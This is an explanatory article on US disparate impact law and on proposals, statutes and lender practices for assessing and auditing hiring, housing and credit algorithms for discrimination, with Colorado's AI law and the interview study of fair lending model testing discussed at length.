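# Disparate impact assessments and external audits of decision-making algorithms

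## Disparate impact, assessments and audits: the basic ideas

In US discrimination law, a practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the intent behind it. A protected group shares a protected characteristic, which is a trait such as race, sex or age on which the law forbids employers, lenders and others to base certain decisions. Companies now use algorithms to help decide whom to interview, whom to lend to and which tenants to accept. There are two main ways to find out whether such an algorithm has a disparate impact. The company can test the algorithm, which is called a disparate impact assessment, or someone outside the company can examine it, which is called an external audit.

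Suppose an employer runs 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants through a hiring algorithm that does not use race as an input. The algorithm recommends 100 of the white applicants (10%) and 60 of the Black applicants (6%). The rate for Black applicants is 0.6 times the rate for white applicants. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 warrants scrutiny.

### How a model that ignores race produces a racial gap

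A gap like this can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the algorithm uses only the distance from each applicant's home to the workplace, because the employer's records show that people with long commutes quit sooner. It recommends 14% of the applicants who live nearby and 4% of those who live far away. Black and white families in the area mostly live in different neighbourhoods, so 60% of the white applicants live nearby but only 20% of the Black applicants do. Out of 1,000 applicants of each race, the algorithm recommends 100 white applicants (84 nearby and 16 distant) and 60 Black applicants (28 nearby and 32 distant). A Black and a white applicant who live equally far away have the same chance of being recommended, so the whole gap comes from where people live.

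An input like commuting distance, which correlates with a protected characteristic, is called a proxy. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, about Evolv, a firm that predicted which workers would quit. Evolv found that distance from work was one of its best predictors but dropped it because of residential segregation, while other companies went on using it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how strong a correlation with race has to be to cause concern, or how useful an input has to be for an employer to keep it anyway. Deleting one proxy may also leave others in the model. ZIP codes, surnames and language preferences can all stand in for race or national origin, as the civil rights lawyer Chiraag Bains points out in a January 2026 briefing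 for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights.

The records used to train a model are another source of gaps. Developers usually train a program on many past cases to find which details go with the outcome of interest, rather than writing the rules by hand. If the managers who made the past decisions kept rejecting graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, the model will learn to mark down new applicants with those degrees. By Bains's account, Amazon trained a recruiting algorithm on ten years of résumés from a mostly male workforce, and the algorithm penalised women's résumés.

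Honest records don't fully solve this. Barocas and Selbst note that a hostile workplace can make people perform worse, so even accurate ratings can reflect the hostility. Records can also include too few people from some groups. If a few older employees and many younger ones excel at a job, and the two groups have different credentials, the program will mostly learn to look for the younger group's credentials. Records can be too coarse as well. An employer that judges people by their university's reputation learns little about their skills, and it will overlook more of the capable people in groups whose members attend famous universities less often.

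Developers also have to choose what to predict, which they call the target. Databases don't directly record who is a "good employee", so someone has to pick a measurable stand-in, such as sales, length of service or a supervisor's rating, and each choice can favour different people. The clearest example in Bains's briefing is a medical algorithm that affected millions of patients and used past spending on care as its measure of medical need. American health systems had historically spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm consistently underestimated how much care they needed. Such a model could predict spending very accurately and still underestimate need.

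### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

An employer could also pick a proxy on purpose, to keep Black applicants out while appearing neutral. That would be disparate treatment, which means deciding about people on the basis of a protected characteristic, whereas disparate impact requires no intent to discriminate. Barocas and Selbst thought deliberate proxies were the lesser worry, because intentional discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from hiding it this way.

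Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (42 U.S.C.), the main federal law on discrimination at work, an employer can justify a disparate impact, but not intentional discrimination, by showing that the practice is a business necessity. The law also forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cutoffs by race or sex. So the employer in the example can't lower the cutoff for Black applicants until the two rates match, and instead has to change what the algorithm uses or what it predicts.

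A lawsuit that Bains recounts shows how much the distinction matters. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the screening platform of the software company Workday and got none of them. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination, finding too little sign of intent, but let the disparate impact claims proceed. The judge also ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. In the usual terms, Workday is the developer, which builds the algorithm, and the employers are deployers, which use it to make decisions about people.

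### Griggs and the three-step test

Disparate impact entered US law through *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a case about a power station in Draper, North Carolina. Until July 1965 the company openly confined Black workers to the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other departments. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began to require new employees to pass two general aptitude tests, as well as hold a high school diploma, to work in any other department. In 1960, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school. In another case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included these two.

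The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, and Duke Power paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. But in 1971 the Supreme Court ruled for the Black workers without dissent. It held that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that an employer whose requirement shuts out Black workers must show that it relates to performance on the job. Duke Power could not show this, because it had adopted the requirements without studying whether they predicted job performance, and white employees who joined before the diploma rule were still doing their jobs well and winning promotions. Employers could still use tests and hire the better-qualified person, but a test had to measure "the person for the job, and not the person in the abstract".

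Later cases and statutes turned this into a test with three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparity that harms a protected group.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists, meaning another practice that would serve the employer's purpose with a smaller disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

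*Griggs* supplied the first two steps, and the Supreme Court added the third in 1975. In 1989 the Court made the second step much easier for employers by leaving the burden of persuasion with the plaintiff. Congress reversed that in 1991 and wrote all three steps into Title VII. In the hiring example, the plaintiff would start with the 10% and 6% figures. The employer would answer that commuting distance predicts who quits and that turnover is a problem in this job. The plaintiff would then look for a model that predicts quitting about as well without using distance. Plaintiffs must normally name the specific practice at fault. If the parts of a decision process cannot be separated, however, the statute lets them challenge the whole process as one practice, a provision that fits opaque algorithms fairly well.

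Housing and credit have their own statutes. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers selling and renting homes, and the Supreme Court confirmed 5–4 in 2015 that it allows disparate impact claims. Bains describes one such claim against SafeRent Solutions, whose tenant-screening score failed to count housing vouchers properly, even though the vouchers pay about 73% of the rent and Black and Hispanic people hold a disproportionate share of them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers lending, where federal regulators also applied disparate impact for nearly 50 years, until the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau abandoned it in 2026 as part of a wider federal retreat, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

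In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) doubted that the three-step test works on algorithms. Developers build these models to find statistical predictors of an outcome, so an employer will often have little trouble at the second step, even if the correlations reflect past prejudice. In their testimony, the two divided troublesome models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good". A "not good enough" model makes more mistakes about some groups, and in principle a plaintiff can point to a corrected version as the alternative. But a model trained on biased ratings will pass a check against those same ratings, and an employer that bought its software off the shelf can hardly be said to refuse a fix it cannot make. A "too good" model accurately predicts a legitimate trait that is unevenly distributed across groups, a problem the doctrine does not clearly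 resolve. Barocas and Selbst still wanted employers to use data, since a formal procedure leaves less room for individual prejudice.

Other critics think the doctrine reaches too far. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, gives the fullest recent version of their argument. It argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer that fears a lawsuit will watch its racial totals and adjust them, which is itself racial discrimination. Its main case is New Haven's fire department, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that this was disparate treatment. That ruling also means the law already penalises employers for overreacting, though the Office replies that the pressure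 to overreact remains. The Office would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The claim in *Griggs* might meet that standard, given the company's history and the timing of its tests. The hiring algorithm in the example probably would not, because nobody there was hiding anything, as is usual with algorithms.

### Assessments and audits

A practical weakness of the three-step test is that courts apply it after the harm, and the plaintiff must begin with numbers that the company holds. Mobley could count the Workday rejections in his own inbox but had no way to know the recommendation rates for other applicants. Assessments and audits are two ways to get those numbers sooner.

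A disparate impact assessment is a documented test in which a developer or deployer follows the three steps, checking whether its system harms protected groups disproportionately, whether the company can justify that harm, and whether a fairer option exists. An external audit is done by someone outside the company and may ask all three questions or only the first.

| | Disparate impact assessment | External audit |
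|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The developer or deployer | Someone outside the company |
| When | Usually before release, and again after a big change | Usually once the system is in use |
| Who sees the result | The company, plus any regulator or court that can demand it | Depends on whether the company hired the auditor |

An audit is "commissioned" if the company hires the auditor. The auditor then reports to the company, and the public learns the result only if the company agrees or a law requires it. An audit is "uncommissioned" if a researcher, journalist or regulator does it without being hired by the company, and that auditor can often publish the findings. The table shows only the usual timing. A company that pays an outside firm to test a model the week before launch has commissioned an audit, even though most companies would do an assessment at that point.

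The company and an outsider also have access to different information. The company has the applications, the model and the power to change it, along with an obvious interest in a favorable result. An outsider may not have that interest, but often has no data either. Both need to know each applicant's race, which the algorithm in the example never used. If the employer did not record it, nobody can calculate the 10% and 6% figures until someone asks the applicants or estimates their race.

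## Proposals to encourage or require assessments

The three-step test does not require a company to check its algorithms for disparate impact before someone sues it. Mark MacCarthy proposed a way to change that in a 2019 report for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. He had earlier run public policy at the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that published a brief on algorithmic fairness in 2017. Most of the report is advice to companies, and the last part is addressed to government.

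### MacCarthy's proposal

The first recommended step is for developers to check, before release, whether their systems disproportionately affect a protected group, for example with the four-fifths rule. MacCarthy thought companies should not leave this to outside researchers or to customers who happen to notice a pattern, as allegedly happened with the credit card that Apple launched with Goldman Sachs.

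If there is a disparity, the developer looks for its source in the model, such as a badly chosen target, skewed records or coarse inputs. The developer can repair some of these faults by oversampling people whom the records under-represent, correcting the records, or collecting new data, although MacCarthy conceded that new data can cost more than it earns. If a repair reduces the disparity at reasonable cost, the company should adopt it. MacCarthy called this search for alternatives the most essential of the three steps and warned that a company that passes up a reasonable repair may be liable under existing law.

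Sometimes a disparity reflects real inequality outside the model, so the model has no flaw to fix. The company could still push the results towards parity by taking account of race, or of a close proxy for it. MacCarthy argued that this is not a technical fix, because it reduces accuracy, involves a moral judgement, and might be considered disparate treatment by a court. The Brookings report leaves the choice to the company. MacCarthy (2018) had gone further in *Standards of Fairness for Disparate Impact Assessment of Big Data Algorithms*, arguing for an exception to the principle of rewarding merit so that organisations could use measures that aim at equal results between groups.

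So a company could follow the whole procedure and still release a system with a large disparity. MacCarthy asked every company in that position to know about the disparity and tell the public.

Developers would also give the analysis to their customers, along with the validation studies they already supply to show that a product is accurate. MacCarthy proposed this in response to the worry that many firms lack the skill to run such tests. He argued that a firm that can't test an algorithm couldn't have built one, so the work falls to the developer. That seems right, but a developer's test can't show how large the gap will be for every customer. In the commuting example, the whole gap came from where Black and white families lived in one area. The same model would produce no gap in a town where both lived equally close to work, and a larger gap in a more segregated town. So someone has to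 test the model again with the deployer's own applicants.

Companies would then let selected outsiders check the results. MacCarthy's model was Social Science One, a project through which Facebook shared data with election researchers. According to the report, independent auditing firms might develop later, like those that examine companies' accounts.

Companies could do all of this voluntarily, and agencies could help with studies of their own. The Federal Reserve had studied credit scores and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, had studied car insurance scores. Both found lower scores for African Americans and Hispanics. But MacCarthy did not expect voluntary efforts to be enough. Courts had grown sceptical of disparate impact claims and algorithms were hard to challenge, so companies had less reason to test their algorithms as protection against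 lawsuits. The report therefore asked Congress to consider amending the existing discrimination statutes to require assessments. Companies would send each assessment to the agency that enforces the relevant statute and make it public. The agencies would gain the power to demand data, run their own assessments and approve outside researchers to do the same.

### Other designs

The Algorithmic Accountability Act, introduced in Congress in 2019, would have required large companies to assess their automated systems for bias and "reasonably address" what they found. It left the crucial details to the FTC, and companies could have kept the assessments private. Its sponsors introduced revised versions in 2022, 2023 and 2025, which added yearly summary reports to the FTC and a public database drawn from them. None of these bills has become law.

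MacCarthy's route has an advantage over a general FTC law. Title VII and the lending and housing statutes already specify who is protected, what a plaintiff has to show and what counts as a defence, so an assessment would have a legal standard to measure against. But the strength of the duty would depend on each agency's interest in it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau abandoned disparate impact in 2026, so if Congress had followed MacCarthy's advice, lenders might now be sending their assessments to an agency that would make little use of them.

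Another group of proposals borrows from environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to study the effects of a major project and its alternatives before approving it, but doesn't require them to choose the least harmful option. Andrew Selbst's *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017) proposed similar "algorithmic impact statements" for police departments that want software to predict crime. A department would compare how well the available tools work and how much they might discriminate, then publish the comparison and take comments. Selbst wanted the statements to produce knowledge that nobody then had, though he accepted that a department determined to discriminate could complete the process unhindered.

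The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, extended the idea to public agencies in general in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018). An agency would assess its own systems, publish the results before acquiring new ones, let outside researchers examine the systems over time, and give people a way to challenge them.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, binding on federal departments since April 2020, requires a department to complete a questionnaire about the system, its data and the people affected. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels require stronger safeguards, and at the top two a human must make the final decision. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions, such as consultation and data checks, has its risk score reduced by 15%. The department scores itself and publishes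 the result online. The directive separately calls for testing the data for unintended bias before launch, but a department can complete the questionnaire without calculating selection rates. The directive does not cover private companies, and a bill that would have regulated their systems died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act requires a "fundamental rights impact assessment" from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe who will be affected, what harm could follow, who will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong, and then notify a national regulator. Most ordinary private employers are not covered. The act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its rules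 on high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

California does not generally require testing for disparate impact, but one set of rules encourages it and another requires a related assessment. Employment regulations in force since October 2025 don't require anti-bias testing, but they make evidence of it, or the lack of it, relevant when a worker brings a discrimination claim over an automated tool. The state's privacy agency separately requires many businesses to write a risk assessment if they use automated technology for significant decisions, and discrimination is among the harms they may have to weigh. Businesses that were already using the technology this way before 2026 have until the end of 2027 to comply. A broader bill that would have required impact assessments failed in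 August 2024. Another, Assembly Bill 1018, would have made developers evaluate their systems for disparate impact. It passed the Assembly in 2025 but stalled in the Senate that September.

| Design | Who assesses | What it covers | Who gets the result | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy | Developers and deployers | Automated decisions under existing discrimination statutes | The enforcing agency and the public | Nothing new, though ignoring a cheap repair risks liability |
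| Selbst | Police departments | Crime-prediction tools and their alternatives | The public, for comment | Nothing |
| AI Now | Public agencies, with outside researchers | Automated systems they use or plan to use | The public | A way for people to challenge the system |
| Canada | Federal departments | Administrative decisions | The public | Safeguards that rise with the score |
| Algorithmic Accountability Acts | Large companies | High-stakes automated decisions | At first nobody, in later versions the FTC | An effort to address the harms found |
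| EU AI Act | Public bodies and some private deployers | Certain high-risk systems | A national regulator | Planned oversight and complaint procedures |

Most of these designs are broader but less thorough than a disparate impact assessment. They cover privacy, safety and dignity as well as discrimination, but few require the comparison of alternatives that MacCarthy thought mattered most.

### Colorado's duty and its replacement

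Colorado came closest to imposing a general duty on private companies. Its bill passed the legislature in under four weeks in the spring of 2024. A very similar Connecticut bill, considered at the same time, had input from Workday, the company Derek Mobley was suing, but it failed. *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, in The Sum & Substance, reports that Colorado's bill passed the House 41–22 and the Senate 28–7. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May.

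The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. Developers and deployers had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". Developers had to give deployers the documents they needed for an assessment, including a description of how the developer had evaluated the system for discrimination before selling it. Deployers had to complete the assessment, repeat it at least once a year, and do another within 90 days of a substantial change to the system.

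The required contents were fairly loose. A deployer had to state the system's purpose and benefits, the kinds of data it took in and produced, the metrics used to judge its performance, and how the deployer monitored it after deployment. The deployer also had to analyse whether the system posed known or foreseeable risks of discrimination and describe the steps taken to reduce them. The statute did not specify a statistic or threshold, or require a search for a less discriminatory alternative. These requirements applied only to the extent that the deployer reasonably knew the information or could get it.

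The attorney general could demand an assessment, but the public could not obtain it through the state's open records law. A deployer that discovered its system had discriminated had 90 days to report itself. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and a company that followed the law's procedures was presumed to have taken reasonable care. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the assessment if they didn't train the system on their own data and met some other conditions. Banks and insurers could rely on comparable rules for their industries.

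Governor Polis signed the bill with misgivings. In a statement quoted in Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*, he objected that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated results "regardless of intent". His description of US law was at best half right, since employers have been liable for unintended discriminatory results since *Griggs* in 1971. Colorado's definition covered only differential treatment or impact that was already "unlawful", and the law added a duty to look for it.

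A week later, sixteen business and technology groups wrote to the governor. In *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (American Financial Services Association, 2024), they complained that the process was rushed, the framework was untested, and Colorado would be at a disadvantage acting alone after Connecticut's bill had died. They also argued that existing employment and discrimination law protected people whatever technology a company used.

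The legislature had given itself until February 2026 to fix the details, and a task force of lawmakers, companies and public interest groups tried to work them out. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) described agreement as within reach on when assessments should happen and which decisions the law should cover. It reported firm disagreement on the exemption for small businesses, on trade secrets, on whether to keep the duty of care, and on whether companies should get a chance to correct violations before the state acted. In 2025 lawmakers could agree only to delay the law's start to 30 June 2026.

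On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in federal court to halt Colorado's AI Act. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists xAI's claims that the law compelled speech, regulated business outside Colorado, was too vague, and denied equal protection. xAI also accused Colorado of trying to build its own "preferred views" into AI systems, according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026). Two weeks later the US Justice Department joined the case, its first intervention against a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

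The government's argument resembled the one its Office of Legal Counsel made against Title VII. The Justice Department (2026) objected that the law forced companies to prevent unintended disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. The complaint quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) argues that a deployer has to monitor outputs, that some disparity is inevitable, and that a deployer afraid of liability will adjust the system until the disparity disappears.

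The law said that using a system solely to widen a pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" was not algorithmic discrimination. A court might well have struck down that clause, but the legislature could have deleted it and kept the assessments. The argument that the law pressured companies to equalise selection rates is harder to evaluate. The law did not require equal rates, and a company with a business reason for its disparity could rely on the usual defence. A cautious company might still have equalised its rates to avoid a dispute with the attorney general.

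No court has ruled on any of this. On 27 April a magistrate judge granted the parties' request for a pause. The attorney general may not start enforcement under the 2024 law, or any replacement passed in that session, over anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI need not make that request until 28 days after the state adopts final rules. As of mid-November 2026, the docket showed no such request.

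The legislature replaced the law within weeks. Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology* (2026) reports that the bill passed on 12 May and the governor signed it on 14 May, nearly seven weeks before the old duties were due to begin. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that opposed the change, says the new law removed the duty of care, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general.

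Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a deployer must tell people that it uses automated technology in a consequential decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the technology's role, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Existing state law again governs discrimination itself. Courts will divide fault between developer and deployer, and neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination onto the other, which may matter a good deal to software vendors. A rejected applicant in Colorado will still be in about the same position as Mobley, because nothing requires the employer to reveal any group's selection rate. The notice will describe only the decision and the technology's role in it, though the applicant can ask for the tool's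 name and the kinds of data it used.

The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, though the court's truce will probably delay enforcement for a while longer. The state expected to need less than half of one extra employee to implement it. In response to the state's draft rules of October 2026, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a twelve-month delay, while EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. The federal campaign against the original Colorado law continued after the state repealed it. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that a new administration proposal singled out that law.

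### Testing the case for a mandate

The argument for making assessments compulsory depends on four claims: algorithms can harm a group without anyone noticing, a test before release can reveal the harm, companies are unlikely to run the test unless the law requires it, and a legal requirement would make them run it well enough to change something.

There is good evidence of hidden harm, and the best example is the medical algorithm that used past spending to measure need. According to MacCarthy's report, hospitals used it and similar software to manage care for 200 million people. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm recommended for extra help, and an unbiased version would have raised their share to 46.5%. Researchers found the problem only after the software was in wide use.

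MacCarthy cites the view that "routine statistical tests" would have caught the model's racial bias. They would have if the tester had compared how sick Black and white patients were at the same score. A developer that checked only whether the model predicted spending accurately would have found nothing wrong. A statute that simply requires an assessment for discrimination therefore does not guarantee a test that would catch this kind of bias.

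MacCarthy made an argument about companies' incentives to test voluntarily but gave no count of how many do. The report's examples are mixed. The medical developer apparently never checked its algorithm. Amazon checked its recruiting model without any legal order to do so, fixed some causes of its bias against women, failed to fix others, and abandoned the project. Mortgage and credit card lenders test widely, but they do so under regulators' scrutiny. This suggests that outside pressure helps, but it doesn't show that a written requirement would create that pressure.

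The last premise has the least evidence behind it. Colorado never enforced its duty, and the closest American trial of a mandate, New York City's law on audits of hiring software, covers only outside audits and a single kind of decision. Canada's questionnaire shows that a government can get its own departments to fill in forms and publish them. Readers can't tell from the published forms whether the exercise makes the departments' decisions fairer, because the forms record plans and precautions more than results.

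### Objections

Some critics of these proposals think existing law is sufficient. Selmi (2022), a legal scholar, argues that many algorithms in use are not the black boxes that critics of algorithms describe, and that disparate impact doctrine can deal even with those that are. Nachbar (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, similarly argues that current discrimination law covers most of what advocates want new rules to cover.

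Other scholars disagree about disparate impact doctrine. Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, argues that applying it mechanically will miss the real sources of bias when the discrimination comes from data, and would have courts read Title VII as directly prohibiting "classification bias". Barocas and Selbst thought a solution would require a wholesale re-examination of what "discrimination" and "fairness" mean. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* falls somewhere between. It would keep the statute but replace rigid tests of statistical significance with a test of reasonableness, because statistical significance means little when a company has millions of records.

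But a mandate can be worthwhile even if Selmi is right about the doctrine, because a good rule doesn't help a plaintiff who can't find out whether anyone has broken it. An assessment duty requires the company to produce the facts needed to apply the liability standard, without changing the standard itself. To rebut this, a defender of existing law would have to show that ordinary lawsuits bring out those facts often enough, and Mobley needed more than 100 rejections and a federal case to begin obtaining them.

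Selmi also argues that algorithms will probably discriminate less than the people they replace, which may well be true. MacCarthy's report cites a 2019 finding by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that a model from the online lender Upstart approved more loans, at lower rates, across all racial groups. But regulators knew this because Upstart had agreed to report its results to them. A claim about algorithms on average doesn't help an employer decide whether to trust a particular one, and a biased model used by hundreds of firms can do more damage than one biased manager.

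The objection's worry about lopsided rules still stands. If only algorithms need an assessment, a company can avoid it by going back to interviews and gut feeling, which nobody tests. Governor Polis raised a version of this worry when he asked what it would mean to create "a separate anti-discrimination framework for AI systems only". The obvious remedy would be to require the same assessment of any standardised selection method, whether it is software or a paper exam like those in *Griggs*. MacCarthy's proposal covers only automated systems, so it would have to be broadened.

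Businesses also object to the cost. Crenshaw fairly complains that Colorado published no estimate of what even its slimmed-down rules would cost them. Comparing selection rates should be cheap for a developer that already holds the data and validates its models. The expensive parts are likely to be the search for alternatives, the legal review and, for an employer that has never recorded race, determining the race of the applicants it has rejected. Colorado's exemption for small deployers and its requirement that developers hand over their documents sensibly placed the cost on those with the expertise.

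Developers of general-purpose tools also feared that customers would misuse the tools and then blame the supplier. Logan Cerkovnik, who runs the Denver company Thumper.ai, gave Colorado Newsline the example of a bank or employer misusing a language model. The 2024 law tied a developer's duty to the "intended and contracted uses" of its system, which partly addresses this concern, and the 2026 act protects developers more explicitly.

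The charge of vagueness is stronger. A company told to guard against "reasonably foreseeable" discrimination, without a specified measure, can't easily know when it has done enough. The legislature could have named a measure, but MacCarthy's 2018 paper explains why that is awkward. Two popular standards of fairness, equal error rates for each group and scores that mean the same thing for each group, conflict mathematically, so an organisation has to choose between them. If the statute leaves the choice open, companies will tend to pick the measure on which they look best. If the statute picks one and adds a threshold, companies start to treat the threshold as a target, which strengthens the Justice Department's complaint about demographic adjustment. A tolerable compromise would be for the statute to specify what a company must calculate and report, and to use the three-step test to decide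 whether a disparity is lawful.

Requiring companies to publish detailed assessments would help answer the objection that mandates produce paperwork and no change. Colorado's text was open to that objection because a deployer could have written a few careful paragraphs about risk, filed them where the public would never see them, and claimed the presumption of reasonable care. Environmental impact statements have long drawn the same criticism. Selbst, writing about policing, answered that a record of the alternatives is worth having even if the agency ignores it, since others can use it. That answer depends on others being able to read the record, and on the company having to include the selection rate for each group, the alternative models it tried, the accuracy of each, and its reasons for rejecting those with smaller gaps between groups.

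## How a lender tests a model for discrimination

MacCarthy wanted developers to test their models before release, and American lenders have done something similar for decades. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans normally has a fair lending programme, with staff and procedures for checking that it obeys credit discrimination law. Banks and their regulators keep this work confidential, so outsiders long had to guess what the testers did.

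*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) gave the first detailed account of how lenders test models for discrimination, based on interviews with 35 people in and around the industry. Emily Black of New York University led the study with Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology and Logan Koepke of Upturn, two organisations that campaign on technology and civil rights. Solon Barocas, one of the three other authors, had earlier doubted that disparate impact law would work well on algorithms.

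The researchers approached more than 100 practitioners through their own contacts and referrals. Those who agreed to talk came from dozens of organisations. By main role, 11 were engineers, 10 worked for vendors or other outside firms, seven were lawyers and seven were current or former regulators. Interviews lasted up to an hour. The researchers asked engineers about metrics and techniques, and lawyers about how disparate impact law shaped the testing. One researcher then labelled each transcript with themes, a second reviewed the labels, and the team grouped about 1,200 labels into broader findings.

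Interviews like these can reveal which steps exist, but they are a poor guide to how common each one is. The researchers spoke to nobody at a smaller lender and to no state regulators, and some details come from only one or two people. Interviewees also had legal reasons to be careful, though many were blunt about their employers. The interviews took place before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) dropped disparate impact from its lending rule, so they describe the programmes just before the federal retreat. Still, everyone who worked at an institution that the lending laws cover described a dedicated fair lending unit.

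### The risk rating and the review of inputs

Suppose a bank builds a model to decide who gets a car loan. The steps in this example are the ones the interviewees described.

The bank first gives the model a risk rating, which determines how much testing it gets. The rating depends mainly on how directly the model affects customers. A model that approves loans or sets interest rates gets the highest rating and the full set of tests, while one that forecasts how many staff a branch needs would get little or no testing. If the bank wrongly rates a model as low-risk, the model may never reach the later steps.

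The lender next reviews each input. A reviewer judges whether the input is itself a protected characteristic and whether it has an understandable connection to repaying a loan. Statistical tests check whether the input correlates so strongly with race or another protected characteristic that it works as a proxy. A former regulator told the researchers that lenders often sort inputs into red, yellow and green lists. Model builders may not use red inputs, yellow inputs need more analysis, and green inputs have a clear and defensible connection to credit.

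For the car loan model, the borrower's record of late payments would presumably go on the green list, and ZIP code might well go on the red one. How often someone has moved recently is a harder case. *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions* (Sandy, Chance and colleagues, 2025) gives it as an example of an input that may predict repayment without a clear business purpose. The paper also cites research in which a borrower's type of computer and style of email address helped predict repayment, and each of those details correlates with race, sex or age.

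Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to set a threshold for proxies. The lists don't set one either, but they require someone to decide about each input and give a reason.

One weakness of the review is that it looks at inputs one at a time, whereas a modern credit model may combine hundreds. Suppose a model has 25 yes-or-no inputs, each a "yes" for 60% of one group and 40% of another, and that the groups are of equal size and the inputs are unrelated within each group. A guess at a person's group based on one input would be right 60% of the time, which may look harmless. A guess based on the majority of all 25 would be right about 85% of the time.

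The review's other weakness is that it mainly catches disparate treatment, open or disguised. An applicant's record of late payments could easily pass the review as a variable and still account for most of the gap between Black and white approval rates. The bank can measure that gap only by comparing the model's results for each group.

### Why the builders can't see the results

Banks usually give that comparison to fair lending staff rather than to the modellers who build the system. Banks call the modellers the "first line of defence" and the fair lending staff the second line. Typically only the second line can see data on applicants' race. One engineer explained that nobody wanted a modeller to put race into a model.

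The reason is that many lenders take the ban on disparate treatment to mean that race data should play no part in building a model, even to make it fairer. Black and colleagues disagree with that reading, but much of the industry follows it. A builder who has never seen the data can't use it, and the lender can say so if a regulator asks.

Many banks also withhold the test results from the people who build the model. An engineer said that when a model does badly, the second line tells the builders to change it, but they aren't allowed to see the analysis and so don't know what to change. They guess and send the model back, and the process repeats. This was tolerable when a credit model was a short formula that someone could rebuild quickly. Interviewees said it works badly with large machine-learning models, which take a long time even to explain to a second team. One engineer said the arrangement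 was part of the reason for leaving a job.

The wall also has an advantage that has little to do with race data. Elicitation's *(Un)supervised*, Bogen's essay on the study, points out that the testers' incentives are not directly tied to releasing the model. An independent tester could still tell the builders which inputs caused the gap. So a company copying the banks could keep its testers independent and share their findings with the builders, without giving the builders individual race data.

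Some banks have begun to do this. In one arrangement, a single team builds the best-performing model it can, freezes it, and only then tests it for disparate impact. Another bank gives its builders an automatic tool that estimates a model's bias without showing them anyone's race, but limits how many times they can run it. A builder who ran it 150 times, changing the model a little each time, could work out which inputs track race, which is much of what the bank meant to hide. The limit seems a sensible compromise if the bank accepts the strict reading of the law, but it also restricts the trial and error that might lead builders to a fairer model.

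### Estimating race from a name and an address

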